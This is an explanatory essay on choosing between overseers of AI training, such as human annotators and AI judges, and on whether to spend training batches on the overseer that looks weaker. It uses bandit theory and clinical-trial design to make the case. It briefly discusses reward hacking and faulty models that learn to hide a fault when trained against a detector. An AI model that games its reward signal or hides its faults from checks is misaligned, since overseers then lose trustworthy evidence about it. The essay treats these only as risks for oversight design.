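# When It Is Justified to Use Weaker Oversight to Learn Which Overseer Is Better

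## Overseers, training signals and the problem of choosing between them

An overseer is the person, model or procedure whose judgments supply the training signal, the information used to update an AI model during training. Overseers include paid annotators, subject experts, other AI models and mixtures of these. A developer usually has more than one to choose from, and often does not know which would produce the best model. One way to find out is to let the overseer that looks worse supervise part of the training and then examine the result, though that part will probably rely on worse judgments than necessary.

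Statisticians have studied this kind of problem since the 1930s, mostly with medical trials in mind. To find out which of two treatments works better, doctors have to give some patients the one they expect to work less well. Much of the theory that applies to overseers comes from that work, as do many of the objections.

### How a judgment changes a model

Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) note in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* that supervision can take the form of labels, reward signals or critiques. A common form for chat models is the preference pair, which consists of two answers to one prompt and a label marking the better one. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) give an example from the PRISM dataset in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians. The prompt asks whether the model knows who the South African president is. Flan-T5-XXL's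 answer is just "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4's answer names Cyril Ramaphosa, adds that political positions can change and recommends checking a recent source. The annotator preferred GPT-4's answer.

The standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), uses such a pair in two steps. The developer first trains a reward model, which scores outputs in place of a human judge. If d is the preferred answer's score minus the other's, the predicted probability of the annotator's choice is 1/(1 + e^(−d)). Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, and a lead of two points gives about 0.88. Training adjusts the reward model to make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible, which for this pair means raising the Ramaphosa answer's score relative to the Zuma answer's. Adding ten points to every score would change nothing, because the probability depends only on the difference between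 scores.

In the second step, the chat model writes answers to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the chat model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty keeps the chat model from drifting too far from where it started. Some methods skip the reward model and train the chat model directly on the pairs. The best known of these is direct preference optimization.

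A single pair among thousands has little effect, but the pairs add up, and none of them records the annotator's reason. The annotator may have preferred GPT-4's answer because Zuma had left office, because it advised checking, or because it was a full sentence. Training passes on an overseer's habits along with its knowledge. If the annotators as a group like caveats, the reward model will learn to score caveats highly and the chat model will produce more of them. An overseer that preferred short answers, or had out-of-date facts, might have labelled the pair the other way, and the same procedure would then have pushed the model towards "Jacob Zuma".

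### Overseers A and B

Suppose a developer has 100 batches of preference pairs to label, and two overseers, A and B, can each label any batch. Based on the evidence so far, the developer thinks A is better. B is therefore the weaker overseer, meaning the one the developer currently expects to produce a worse trained model. B may still turn out to be better.

This kind of uncertainty is common. Suppose A is a team of human annotators and B is an AI judge. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook that is still being revised, offers the rule of thumb that human labels are "high-noise and low-bias" and AI labels are the reverse. Human errors scatter, so they tend to average out over a large number of labels. An AI judge's errors are more likely to repeat in the same direction, and the model learns them. Which problem is worse presumably depends on the task and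 the amount of data. Lambert says nobody has fully established in which domains AI feedback is better than human feedback. A developer could reasonably favour the annotators and still think there is a one in four chance that the AI judge is the better overseer.

Theorists call repeated choice among options of unknown quality a multi-armed bandit problem, after the slot machine known as the one-armed bandit, and they call the options arms. Exploitation means picking the arm that currently looks best, while exploration means picking one that looks worse because the result will inform later choices. *Modeling Human Decision-making in Generalized Gaussian Multi-armed Bandits* (2013) defines exploration more broadly, as picking any arm other than the one with the highest estimated average. For overseers, the definition has to include the purpose, because a developer who uses B only to cut costs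 also picks an arm with a lower estimate but is not trying to learn anything about B.

Regret is the total loss compared with having used the best option throughout. Suppose each batch from the better overseer improves the model by 1 point on some trusted test, and each batch from the other by 0.8. If A is better and the developer gives B ten batches, the regret is ten times 0.2, or 2 points. If B is better and the developer uses A for all 100 batches, the regret is 20 points, and the developer never learns that B was better. (In practice, the gains do not simply add up, because what a model gains from one batch depends on the earlier ones.) The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) explains that every round on a worse arm adds to the regret, but a player who explores too little may settle on the wrong arm and lose more.

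The smaller the gap between two overseers, the more a developer loses in finding out which is better. The number of exploratory rounds needed to tell them apart grows in proportion to one over the square of the gap. If the gap between A and B halves, each batch given to the worse overseer loses half as much, but the developer needs four times as many batches, so the total loss doubles.

Whether the trial is worth that loss depends on the horizon, the number of later decisions that the information can improve. After ten batches with B, the developer in the example has 90 left on which to use what the trial has shown. If there were only fifteen batches in all, the same trial would leave five. If the gap between the overseers is small and the horizon is short, the developer may not have time to identify the better one. The horizon can extend beyond the present model, since a developer who expects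 to use the same two overseers on the next model can apply the lesson there too.

### Three reasons for using a weaker overseer

The simplest reason to use a weaker overseer is money. As of 2026, by Lambert's figures, one piece of human preference data costs about $1 or more, and sometimes above $10 per prompt, while a label from a strong AI model costs less than a cent. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) estimated that an AI label cost $0.06 and a human one $0.67, excluding costs such as training the annotators. At these prices a developer may accept somewhat worse labels to get many more of them. Lambert also describes sending the hard cases to humans and most of the rest to an AI judge, an approach that has done well on broader tests. A developer can be certain that humans are more accurate and still send most of the work to an AI judge to save money.

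A developer may also use a weaker overseer to learn about the task. In teacher selection, which Liu and colleagues treat as a problem of experimental design, an algorithm chooses both the next comparison and the annotator to ask. Each annotator is assigned a number that measures how closely their choices track the true quality of the answers. The aim is a more accurate reward model, so annotator quality matters here only as a means to learning which answers are good. The most useful annotator is not necessarily the most accurate one, because a label that anyone could have predicted carries little information.

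What follows is mainly about the remaining reason, which is to learn which overseer is better. The developer lets B label some of the batches, compares how A's and B's labels affect the model, and then chooses between A and B for the rest. To make this comparison, the developer needs a reference judge that is independent of both and is not used in training. Bowman and colleagues describe experiments with a similar arrangement, which they call sandwiching. People without expert knowledge try to get a model to perform a difficult task reliably without help from experts, and the experts evaluate how well they did only at the end.

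One way to tell the reasons apart is to suppose that someone trustworthy tells the developer that A is the better overseer. Any cost advantage B had would remain, and B's labels might still reveal something about the task, but the developer would no longer have a reason to compare the two. In practice the motives mix, because a laboratory that trains on cheap labels to save money can also check how well they worked, though it learns nothing about B unless it does.

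AI safety research often uses "weak" in a different sense, to describe an overseer who is less capable than the model they supervise. In a LessWrong forum post, Ansh compares two responses to that problem. Scalable oversight strengthens the overseer, for instance by giving a human rater AI-written critiques of the answers. Weak-to-strong generalization tries to get a strong model to generalize correctly from a weak overseer's flawed labels. Here, calling B weaker than A compares only the two overseers, and both could be far more or far less capable than the model.

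### The comparison with medicine

A randomized trial assigns patients to treatments by chance and compares the results. If doctors chose the treatments, they might give the new drug to healthier patients, which would make it look better than it is. Equal randomization gives every arm the same fixed probability throughout the trial, so with two arms each assignment is a coin toss. *Multi-armed Bandit Models for the Optimal Design of Clinical Trials* (Villar, Bowden and Wason, 2015) explains that in a large enough trial, fixed probabilities remove systematic differences between the groups, including differences in factors nobody has thought of. Choosing the overseer for each batch by coin toss likewise prevents B from getting all the easy prompts.

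Response-adaptive randomization also assigns by chance, but the probabilities shift towards the treatment with better results so far. If the new drug is ahead after forty patients, the next patient might have a two-in-three chance of getting it. The idea goes back to a 1933 paper by William Thompson, who proposed using the results so far to calculate the probability that each treatment is the better one, and letting that probability guide the assignment. The US Food and Drug Administration's *E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025), a draft guideline from an international council of regulators and drug companies, gives the main benefit as exposing fewer participants to an inferior treatment. The main concern it raises is that the method can produce false positives when results drift over time for reasons unrelated to the treatments.

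Response-adaptive randomization is one of the most disputed subjects in medical statistics, according to Robertson, Lee and colleagues (2020). Their paper, *Response-adaptive randomization in clinical trials*, quotes respected statisticians both for the method and flatly against it. The same family of methods, which includes bandit algorithms, has spread through machine learning, and some researchers use these methods to select reward models during training. *Exploration and Persuasion* (2024) recounts that bandit problems were first motivated by the design of "ethical" medical trials, which would yield useful data while doing as little harm as possible to the people in them. But Villar and colleagues wrote in 2015 that nobody had yet applied the bandit model to an actual trial.

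The comparison is apt because in both settings someone receives the option believed worse so that later choices improve. Villar and colleagues describe two goals, identifying the best treatment and treating the patients in the trial as well as possible. They point out that the first limits the second, because finding the best treatment means giving every treatment to somebody. The developer with overseers A and B faces the same conflict. Medical researchers have also had to defend the practice publicly, to patients and ethics committees, and have developed ideas for doing so, such as equipoise, which means real uncertainty about which treatment is better.

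But training differs greatly from a drug trial in who is harmed and who benefits. A patient who gets the worse drug bears the loss, while most of those who benefit from the knowledge are other people, which is one reason doctors must ask for consent. In training, the model that had the worse supervision may benefit later from the better choice of overseer. Any remaining harm falls on the developer and on the model's eventual users, who will usually not know about the experiment.

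Patients in a trial are also separate people, and one patient's treatment does not normally affect another's response, so the trial can compare groups. A model in training is a single subject, and batches from A and B both change the same parameters. If the developer alternates between the overseers and the model improves, it may be hard to tell whose labels were responsible. This is closer to giving one patient two drugs in turn, when the first may still be in the blood as the second begins.

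A developer can, however, copy the model, train one copy on A's labels and the other on B's, and keep whichever turns out better. Trying B then costs mostly the price of the labels and the computing time, and the model that people end up using need not have had any of B's supervision. This helps less when training runs are large. Lambert reports that in research on how reinforcement learning scales, a single test run can take 10,000 to 100,000 hours of processor time on specialized chips. The upper figure is roughly what the whole reinforcement-learning stage took for Olmo 3.1 Think 32B, an openly released model that trained for four weeks on 200 of those chips. A developer who cannot afford a second run of that size has to try B on a smaller copy or for a shorter time, or mix the two overseers within one run.

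## What makes an overseer weaker, and what can be learned without training on it

The developer with overseers A and B called B weaker because B seemed likely to produce the worse model. The developer ultimately cares about an overseer's training value, meaning how good a model trained on its labels turns out to be, and nobody can observe that without a training run. A developer can more easily check an overseer's accuracy, which is the share of preference pairs on which it picks the better answer.

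Accuracy is an imperfect measure of an overseer's value for training, because a less accurate overseer can be the better one to train on if its mistakes are less systematic. Suppose overseer A labels 80% of answer pairs correctly and overseer B only 75%, but nearly all of A's mistakes favour longer answers, while B's are scattered. A model trained on A's labels may learn to pad its answers, whereas B's labels contain no such pattern to learn.

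### How well accuracy predicts the trained model

Reward models are a convenient test case because a researcher can score one against an answer key and then train a model with it. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) did both in *RewardBench 2*. Their benchmark has 1,865 prompts in areas such as factual accuracy, mathematics and safety. For most prompts, the reward model must score the one correct answer above three incorrect ones, so guessing would be right 25% of the time.

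They first tried 113 reward models on best-of-16 sampling, in which a language model writes sixteen answers and the reward model picks one. This involves no training, and benchmark scores predicted the results well, with a correlation of 0.87. They then used 17 reward models to train copies of one language model, Tulu 3 8B SFT, which averaged 54.1 on nine tests beforehand. Here are five of the 17:

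| Reward model | Benchmark score | Average with best-of-16 | Average after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built on Llama 8B Instruct | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |
| Built on Tulu, two sources of preference data | 67.9 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| Built on Tulu, one source, one pass through the data | 55.6 | 51.5 | 60.7 |
| Built on Tulu, one source, three passes | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
| Built on Tulu, labels deliberately flipped | 6.1 | 20.8 | 38.0 |

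(The last two columns average different sets of tests, so only comparisons within a column mean anything.)

The reward model with the highest benchmark score was the best of these five at picking answers, but training with it barely changed the model's performance. Training with a reward model that scored 23 points lower on the benchmark raised the average by six points. Excluding three reward models that the researchers had spoiled on purpose, the three with the highest benchmark scores produced the three worst models.

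The main reason seems to be that those three high scorers were built on Llama 8B Instruct, a different model from the one in training, although both descend from the same base model. Accuracy made almost no difference among nine other reward models, which came from the Tulu line and had learned from the same kind of prompts as the training run used. Their benchmark scores ranged from 49.8 to 68.7, yet the models they trained all finished between 59.5 and 60.7.

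Malik and colleagues reported the best checkpoint they found for each reward model across a variety of settings, which probably narrows the differences between reward models, so a developer who trains only once might see larger ones. Accuracy was still useful for ruling out very bad overseers, since the language model trained with the worst of the flipped reward models performed far worse than it had before training. But accuracy may not help in choosing among good reward models. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) had already found that among top models, scores on the original RewardBench correlated negatively with the results of training.

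### How an accurate overseer can teach badly

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives a mathematical reason why accuracy is not enough to make a reward model effective for training. How strongly reinforcement learning pushes a model towards an answer depends on how far that answer scores above the model's average. If a reward model ranks every answer correctly but gives them all nearly the same score, the model being trained gets very little push.

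The relevant quantity is reward variance, the spread of scores across the answers the model is likely to write. It equals half the average squared difference in score between two such answers. Razin and colleagues prove that improving by a fixed amount takes time at least proportional to 1/∛V, where V is the variance at the start of training. If the gaps between scores shrink tenfold, the variance falls a hundredfold and this minimum time rises by a factor of about 4.6. The minimum does not depend on accuracy, which is determined only by the order of the scores.

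To test this, the researchers trained a language model with 2.8 billion parameters and treated the scores of another reward model, ArmoRM, as the truth, so they knew the right answer to every comparison. Five ordinary reward models correctly ranked between 59% and 66% of pairs of the language model's own answers. The researchers made a sixth by squeezing the true scores together without changing their order. It ranked every pair correctly, but on a common scale its scores had a variance of only 0.11, against 0.31 to 0.63 for the ordinary models. The language model improved much more slowly when trained with this sixth model than with less accurate ones. For the first couple of passes through the training prompts, one of the ordinary reward models even worked better than the true scores.

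After one pass, the correlation with true improvement was 0.83 for reward variance and −0.28 for accuracy on the model's own answers. The average of the two had the highest correlation, at 0.94. These figures come from only seven sets of scores, one of them constructed to illustrate the point, and Razin and colleagues warn that accuracy does not always correlate negatively with improvement. Accuracy matters more as training goes on. With an inaccurate reward model, true quality levels off sooner and may fall because of reward hacking, in which the model finds answers that the reward model overrates.

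In the experiment, ArmoRM labelled the training data for all five ordinary reward models. The models differed only in how many of the labelled answers came from the language model itself rather than an existing dataset, yet this difference was enough to double the reward variance. An overseer's training value therefore depends partly on which answers it labels, and a developer who gives B a poor selection of answers may wrongly conclude that B is a poor overseer.

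### Labelling the same outputs

The least risky way to compare two overseers, A and B, is to have both label the same outputs but train only on A's labels. B's labels then cost money but don't affect the model. When A and B agree, they are both right or both wrong, so only their disagreements can show which is better. When they disagree on a preference pair, exactly one of them is right, assuming one answer is better.

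Suppose overseers A and B label 1,000 pairs and disagree on 200. The reference judge reviews those 200 and sides with A on 120 and B on 80. A then has 40 more correct labels than B, a lead of four percentage points in accuracy. If the overseers were equally accurate, chance would typically produce a difference of about 14, the square root of 200, so a lead of 40 is hard to explain by chance. The reference judge needed to review only a fifth of the pairs.

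The labels can also give some indication of how useful they would be for training. The developer can train a reward model on each overseer's labels and measure how widely its scores for the main model's answers vary, since Razin and colleagues' combined measure doesn't require training the language model itself.

But all the answers come from a model that A has been training. If B were training the model instead, it would move towards answers that B overrates, and the comparison may contain few of those. A reward model's accuracy can depend heavily on where the answers come from. One of Razin and colleagues' reward models, trained only on the existing dataset, was right on 76% of pairs from that dataset and 59% of pairs from the model in training. Malik and colleagues also found that reward models tend to rank answers from their own base model higher than other reward models do. An AI judge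 may therefore look better or worse depending on which model wrote the answers.

An overseer can also be a procedure, and side-by-side labelling works for comparing procedures. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) compared two ways for a weaker AI model to judge a stronger one. In consultancy, the stronger model solves a problem and argues for its solution, and the judge decides whether the solution is correct. In debate, a critic also tells the judge whether it agrees with the solution and why. The problems were 976 programming tasks and 120 visual logic puzzles. They were hard for the judges but easy to mark, because a program either passes its tests or fails, and each puzzle has one correct grid.

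The labels were scored by macro-F1, which averages a judge's performance on correct and incorrect solutions. If 70% of solutions were correct, a judge that approved everything would have 70% accuracy but a macro-F1 of only 41%. Debate raised macro-F1 by 14 to 16 points for three of the five pairs of models and had no measurable effect for the other two. For one of the three pairs that improved, the gain fell to about 7 points with a simpler prompt.

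Where debate worked, judges approved fewer wrong solutions. Elasky and colleagues consider wrong approvals the more important error to fix because they teach the model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, while rejecting a right solution only withholds a reward. The critic's opening statement produced almost all of the gain, so a developer could save resources by leaving out the rebuttals.

In the two pairs where debate failed, the critic was no better than the judge alone at spotting errors. The judges also checked less for themselves once a critic had spoken. When the judge was gpt-oss-20B, an open model from OpenAI, it had checked the solution itself in 67–82% of the correct verdicts under consultancy, but in only 16–31% under debate. The researchers acknowledge that five pairs are too few to establish a rule. Still, a developer can test in advance, on the tasks at hand, whether the critic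 spots errors better than the judge and whether the judge verifies what the critic says.

The experiment by Elasky and colleagues shows that debate can be the more accurate overseer, but they did not train a model on any of these labels. They caution that better labels do not guarantee a better model, so debate's value for training is still unknown.

### Testing overseers on work that experts can check

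Side-by-side labelling needs someone who can settle the disagreements. For some tasks nobody can do that reliably, but experts may be able to do it for similar tasks. Sandwiching uses those similar tasks and keeps the experts out until the final evaluation. In the full version, the experts then compare the non-experts' model with one produced under their own careful supervision. This measures training value without involving the main model.

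In a simpler experiment in 2022, Bowman and colleagues let participants chat with a model they could not retrain, and used existing answer keys in place of experts. The questions, 100 per task, came from specialist exams and from long stories that participants had only five minutes to read. Participants with the model's help were about 10 percentage points more accurate than the model alone, and up to 36 points more accurate than they were without it.

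The study also showed how much the people within one overseer can differ. Each of the two tasks had five participants, one of whom did far better than the rest. On the exam questions, that person scored 84% unaided and the others 57%. The researchers excluded both high scorers from the results because the design requires participants who lack the relevant skills. That was reasonable for their purpose, but a developer considering hiring such a group would want to know about them.

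Sandwiching can show that an overseer fails on tasks whose answers are known. If B cannot supervise answers to exam questions, there is little reason to trust it with harder material. Success is harder to interpret because the developer has to assume it will carry over to tasks that experts cannot check, which are usually the tasks that require a new kind of overseer.

### Training a copy

Training separate copies of the model on A's and B's labels measures training value directly. Malik and colleagues made this kind of comparison in their 17 runs and found a problem that the benchmark scores did not show. If the copies start from the current version of the main model and train for as long as the real run would, little uncertainty remains about how the real run would turn out. The developer needs to repeat the runs, because a single result may be due to luck. Razin and colleagues ran each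 of theirs three times.

Training a smaller copy takes less compute, but the best overseer for it may not be the best one for the main model. Razin and colleagues prove, for a simplified kind of model, that one reward model can train some starting models better than another reward model does, and train others much worse. The proof depends on reward variance, because a reward model may give clearly different scores to the answers one model tends to write and nearly equal scores to another's. They also trained several language models from the Pythia and Llama families with the same four public reward models, and the best reward model varied from one language model to the next. B could therefore be the better overseer for a small copy but the worse one for the main model.

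Shortening the run is risky because an overseer that teaches quickly can look better at first, before the model has had time to exploit its mistakes. In Razin and colleagues' experiments, a learned reward model would have looked better than the true scores if the comparison had stopped after one or two passes. A developer who expects a long main run should be wary of a short trial that B wins, particularly if B is known to be less accurate.

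### The reference judge

Each of these comparisons needs a reference to settle disagreements or grade the trained copies. Program tests and answer keys work well where they exist. For open-ended work, the reference is usually expert opinion, and experts disagree with each other.

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) measured how much researchers disagree about proposals for AI safety research, as part of building a test of whether AI models can judge such proposals. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored 135 proposals, with four researchers scoring each one. At first, their preferences between two proposals for the same question matched those of other researchers only 53% of the time, barely above chance. The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Among the judgments they now held with strong confidence,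 agreement was 68%. Some of the disagreement was about whether a technique would work, and some arose because one person had misread the proposal.

To get a usable standard, Baig and colleagues kept only confident judgments in which a researcher's scores for the two proposals differed by at least two points out of five. That left 92 pairs, on which they estimate human agreement at 77%. The best AI model they tested, Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers' judgments 60% of the time. Most of the others were near chance, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the leaders on general tests of AI agents. With so few pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about ten percentage points either way.

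A developer could check any AI judge for some of the mistakes these models made. Reversing the order of two proposals changed a model's stated probability by as much as 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that prompted it, although they were instructed not to. A reader of *TASTE* on LessWrong objected that neither side had a fair chance. By the reader's estimate, the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, and Fable 5 did little reasoning and could not search the web. If that is right, a developer could get a better reference judge by paying for more time.

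An unreliable reference judge makes overseers look more alike than they are. If the judge is right with probability r and its mistakes are independent of A's and B's, A's lead shrinks on average to 2r − 1 times its true size. In the earlier example, A was right on 120 of the 200 disagreements and B on 80, a lead of 40. A judge who was right 77% of the time would show a lead of about 22 on average, which chance could plausibly produce. The developer would need 3.4 times as many disagreements to get evidence as strong as before. With a judge who was right 60% of the time, the average lead would shrink to 8, and the developer would need 25 times as many disagreements.

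More data will not help if the reference judge makes the same mistakes as one of the overseers. If B is an AI judge and the reference is a related model, both may overrate the same answers, and a larger sample would only make the developer more confident in the wrong conclusion.

Sometimes a developer can measure results instead of relying on expert opinion. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) tested how well AI models design experiments by having a separate coding agent run the experiments and measuring how much computing the model needed to reach a given score. On eight research tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 needed less than half as much computing as the best human expert. Designing experiments is a different skill from choosing between written proposals, so this result does not contradict *TASTE*. The method gives a developer a reference that does not depend on experts agreeing, but it requires running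 the experiments.

### Why the best overseer may stay out of training

If a developer trains a model on the judgments of an excellent reference judge, as they will be tempted to do, the model will learn to satisfy that judge in particular, and the judge's approval will no longer be independent evidence that the model is good. Matt MacDermott similarly argues, in a post about detectors, that it matters whether developers use a detector to validate a model or train the model against it.

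Suppose a developer has 100 candidate models, of which 20 are sound and 80 have a hidden fault. The reference judge passes 90% of the sound models and 20% of the faulty ones. If the developer uses it only as a final check, 18 sound models and 16 faulty ones will pass, so a model that passes has a 53% chance of being sound, up from 20%. If the developer instead rewards the models during training for passing, some of the faulty ones may improve, but others may learn to hide the fault. Once all 100 pass, the developer can no longer use the check to distinguish sound models from faulty ones.

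Even a final check loses some of its value when it is reused. A developer who keeps discarding models that fail and trying again will eventually select one that passes by luck or because the judge cannot detect its fault. This selection pressure is much weaker than the pressure in training, where the judge's verdicts are used to adjust the model's parameters directly.

So the best available overseer may have to stay out of training, and the developer must choose between A and B even though both are worse than the reference judge. That alone does not justify having B supervise part of the main run. Side-by-side labelling can show whether B's labels are right more often than A's, and a copy of the model trained on B's labels will probably show whether they teach it to pad its answers. A trial in the main run is exploration worth considering only if it could settle something these methods cannot,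 such as how the full-sized model will respond to long training under B when the developer cannot afford a second run of that length.

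## When the information is worth the worse supervision

Letting B supervise part of the main run will probably make the model worse at first, but it will help the developer make a better choice of overseer later. Suppose the developer tests B for n batches, expecting to lose d points on each compared with using A, and expects the test result to gain g points on each of N later batches. The test is worthwhile on average if N × g is greater than n × d.

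The gain g is the hardest of these to estimate because it comes only from cases in which the test leads the developer to switch from A to B. So g is the chance of a switch multiplied by the average improvement per batch if the developer switches. The total expected gain, N × g, is the value of information.

### A test of 50 batches

Suppose the developer has used A for a long time and knows how much its labels improve the model. They expect a batch of labels from B to add 1 point less than a batch from A on a trusted test, and their uncertainty about this gap has a standard deviation of 2 points. If their uncertainty follows a bell curve, there is about a two-in-three chance that B is between 3 points worse and 1 point better, and a 31% chance that B is better than A.

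If the developer could learn the exact gap, they would switch to B in the 31% of cases where B is better, gaining an average of 1.28 points in those cases. Knowing the gap is therefore worth about 0.40 points per later batch. The general formula is sφ(d/s) − dΦ(−d/s), where s is the standard deviation, φ is the height of the standard bell curve and Φ(−x) is the area under it more than x standard deviations below the middle. Chernoff (1967), in *Sequential Models for Clinical Trials*, used an equivalent expression for what a doctor would gain from knowing at the outset how good a new drug was.

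A real test is less informative. Suppose the developer gives B 50 batches, with an expected loss of 50 points, and each batch's measured effect has random noise with a standard deviation of 10 points. Averaging over 50 batches reduces the noise to about 1.4 points. The developer should combine the result with their earlier estimate, giving the result two-thirds of the weight. They would switch only if B led by more than half a point per batch in the test. The chance of that is 27%, and B's true lead in those cases would average about 1 point, so the test adds an average of about 0.27 points per later batch. At that rate, it would take about 185 more batches to make up the expected loss.

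A 10-batch test sacrifices less supervision and makes up the loss after about 100 later batches. A one-batch test is too short, because B would have to come out more than 25 points ahead to outweigh the developer's earlier estimate, and the chance of that is about 0.5%. That test loses only 1 point, but making up the loss takes about 1,500 later batches. A developer who tries B on one batch out of caution will usually accept worse supervision without learning enough to change their mind.

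### An overseer known to be worse

The value of a test depends heavily on how uncertain the developer is. In this table, the expected gap is always 1 point and the test loses 50 points.

| Standard deviation of the developer's estimate | Chance that B is better | Later batches needed if the test were perfect | Later batches needed with the noisy test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 31% | 126 | 185 |
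| 1 point | 16% | 600 | 5,100 |
| 0.5 points | 2% | 11,800 | about 2 trillion |

In the last row, B would have to come out more than 8 points ahead per batch to change the developer's mind, so the noisy test is almost certain to be a waste. If the developer were sure that B was worse, no horizon would be long enough. Using B might show how much worse it was, but that would not change which overseer to choose. **An overseer known to be worse has no exploration value for the ranking.**

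This is also why comparisons that weaken supervision less should come first. Suppose side-by-side labelling leaves the expected gap at 1 point but reduces the standard deviation from 2 to 1. The same 50-batch test then needs 5,100 later batches, instead of 185, for its expected benefit to make up for the worse supervision during the test. The developer should calculate the value of a trial in the main run from the uncertainty that remains after these earlier comparisons, which may be small.

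### When to stop

The developer does not have to fix the length of the test in advance. Chernoff considered a standard drug with a known success rate, a new drug with an unknown one, and N patients who will each get one or the other. Since the doctors learn nothing from giving the standard drug, they should start with the new one if it is worth trying at all. They should keep using it until the evidence against it is strong enough, then give all the remaining patients the standard drug.

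Abandoning an option requires stronger evidence when more of the horizon remains. For a new drug about which little is known beforehand, Chernoff calculated that after treating 1% of the patients, doctors should stop using it only if its results are about two standard deviations behind the standard drug's. After 10% of the patients, about 1.1 standard deviations is enough, and halfway through, about 0.6. The threshold is higher early on because more patients would miss out if doctors discarded a good drug by mistake.

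If the test's length has to be fixed, it should grow more slowly than the total number of batches. *Determination of the optimal sample size for a clinical trial* (Stallard, Miller and colleagues, 2016) proves for a broad class of outcomes that the best trial size grows with the square root of the number of patients. With the developer's original beliefs and the same noise, the best test of B uses about 60 batches out of 1,000 and about 230 out of 10,000.

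### The Anscombe and Colton model

Often the developer does not know A's quality exactly either. The statisticians F. J. Anscombe and Theodore Colton each published an analysis of this case in 1963. *Sequential Medical Trials Involving Paired Data* (Chernoff and Petkau, 1979) describes the model, in which N patients need one of two treatments. Doctors first treat n pairs, choosing at random which patient in each pair gets which treatment, and then give the remaining N − 2n patients whichever treatment seems better.

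During the trial, one patient in every pair gets the worse treatment. After it, all the remaining patients get the worse treatment if the doctors have chosen wrongly. A longer trial increases the loss to patients during the trial and reduces the loss afterwards.

Colton worked out the best fixed length. If the doctors initially have no reason to favour either treatment, it is

n = N / (3 + √(9 + 4N/r)),

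where r is the variance of the noise in one pair's difference, divided by the variance of the doctors' initial uncertainty about the true difference. (Variance is the square of the standard deviation.) With standard deviations of 10 and 2, as in the developer's case, r is 25. The trial should then include about 25 of 100 batches, 125 of 1,000 or 460 of 10,000.

For 1,000 batches, the expected loss is about 100 points during the trial and 108 from choosing wrongly afterwards. If the developer picked an overseer by coin toss without comparing the two, the expected loss would be about 800 points. Exploration is worth much more here than in the first example because the developer has no preferred overseer to give up while testing.

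Anscombe proposed a rule for stopping early. In its simplest form, the doctors stop once the probability that they are wrong about which treatment is better falls to n/N. With 1,000 patients, they would stop after 10 pairs if that probability were 1% or less, and after 100 pairs if it were 10% or less. This rule was close to optimal in the cases Chernoff and Petkau calculated, where the best possible rule had at least 94% of its expected loss. They also showed that the expected loss grows in proportion to √N with the best fixed trial length, but only as (log N)² with the best stopping rule. If N grows from 10,000 patients to a million, the first loss rises tenfold and the second a little more than twofold.

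These thresholds are often much looser than the ones researchers use to establish that a treatment works. In one of Stallard and colleagues' examples, the recommended trial would lead to adopting a new treatment 39% of the time even if it were only just good enough to break even. This is acceptable because adopting a break-even treatment loses nothing on average, and the trial would almost never miss a treatment that was much better. A developer who only has to choose between A and B can reasonably act on evidence that would be too weak to publish.

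The arms can also differ in size. Another of Stallard and colleagues' examples is based on a vaccine trial among Navajo infants, with a horizon of 108,000 children over 20 years. The best design gives the vaccine to 3,162 children and a placebo to 1,585. More children get the vaccine because it is expected to work better and its effect is less certain. Likewise, a developer who expects A to be better than B can give A more of the test batches.

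### Thompson sampling

Thompson's 1933 method sets the odds of using each overseer based on the results so far, without separating the test from later use. *Analysis of Thompson Sampling for the multi-armed bandit problem* (2011) describes the method for outcomes that are either successes or failures, such as whether the reference judge approves of a result.

At the start, the developer treats every success rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely for each overseer. After s successes and f failures, their belief about that overseer's success rate is a beta distribution with parameters s + 1 and f + 1. Its mean is (s + 1)/(s + f + 2), and it narrows as results accumulate. Before each new use, the developer draws one random success rate from each overseer's distribution and picks the overseer with the higher draw. They then update that overseer's distribution with the outcome.

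Suppose A has succeeded 8 times out of 10 and B twice out of 4. A's curve has an average of 75% and B's has one of 50%, but B's is wider because B has had fewer trials. B's draw will be higher about 14% of the time, so B has about a 14% chance of being used next. If B is used and succeeds, that chance rises to about 21%, and if it fails, the chance drops to about 7%. At every step, the chance of using an overseer equals the probability, given the results so far, that it is the better one.

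The method therefore stops testing an overseer once the evidence has ruled it out. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (2017) gives an example with three options, which the method would choose about 82%, 0% and 18% of the time. The second option is almost certainly not the best, so more data on it wouldn't help. A method that explored by picking options at random would keep testing it.

However, Thompson sampling does not account for the horizon. Robertson and colleagues call such methods myopic because they use only past results and ignore how many patients are still to come. In the example above, B would have a 14% chance of being used even for the last batch, when there are no later decisions to improve. Robertson and colleagues also describe newer methods that plan ahead, including one from 2017 that explicitly accounts for a finite horizon.

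### The least exploration that will do

In 1985 Tze Leung Lai and Herbert Robbins proved a lower limit on how often the weaker option must be used by any strategy that does well in the long run whichever option is better. Always using A is not such a strategy, because it would fail badly if B were better.

For outcomes that are either right or wrong, *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012) gives the formula. If the weaker overseer is right with probability p and the better one with probability q, then over T uses a good strategy must use the weaker one at least about

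ln T / kl(p, q) times, where kl(p, q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

The quantity kl measures how easily one can tell from results that the success rate is p and not q. Suppose A labels 85% of pairs correctly and B 80%, and the developer needs 10,000 labels. Then kl is about 0.0090 and ln T is 9.21, so B must supply roughly 1,000 of the labels. That produces about 50 more wrong labels than using A throughout, compared with 500 more if B supplied every label.

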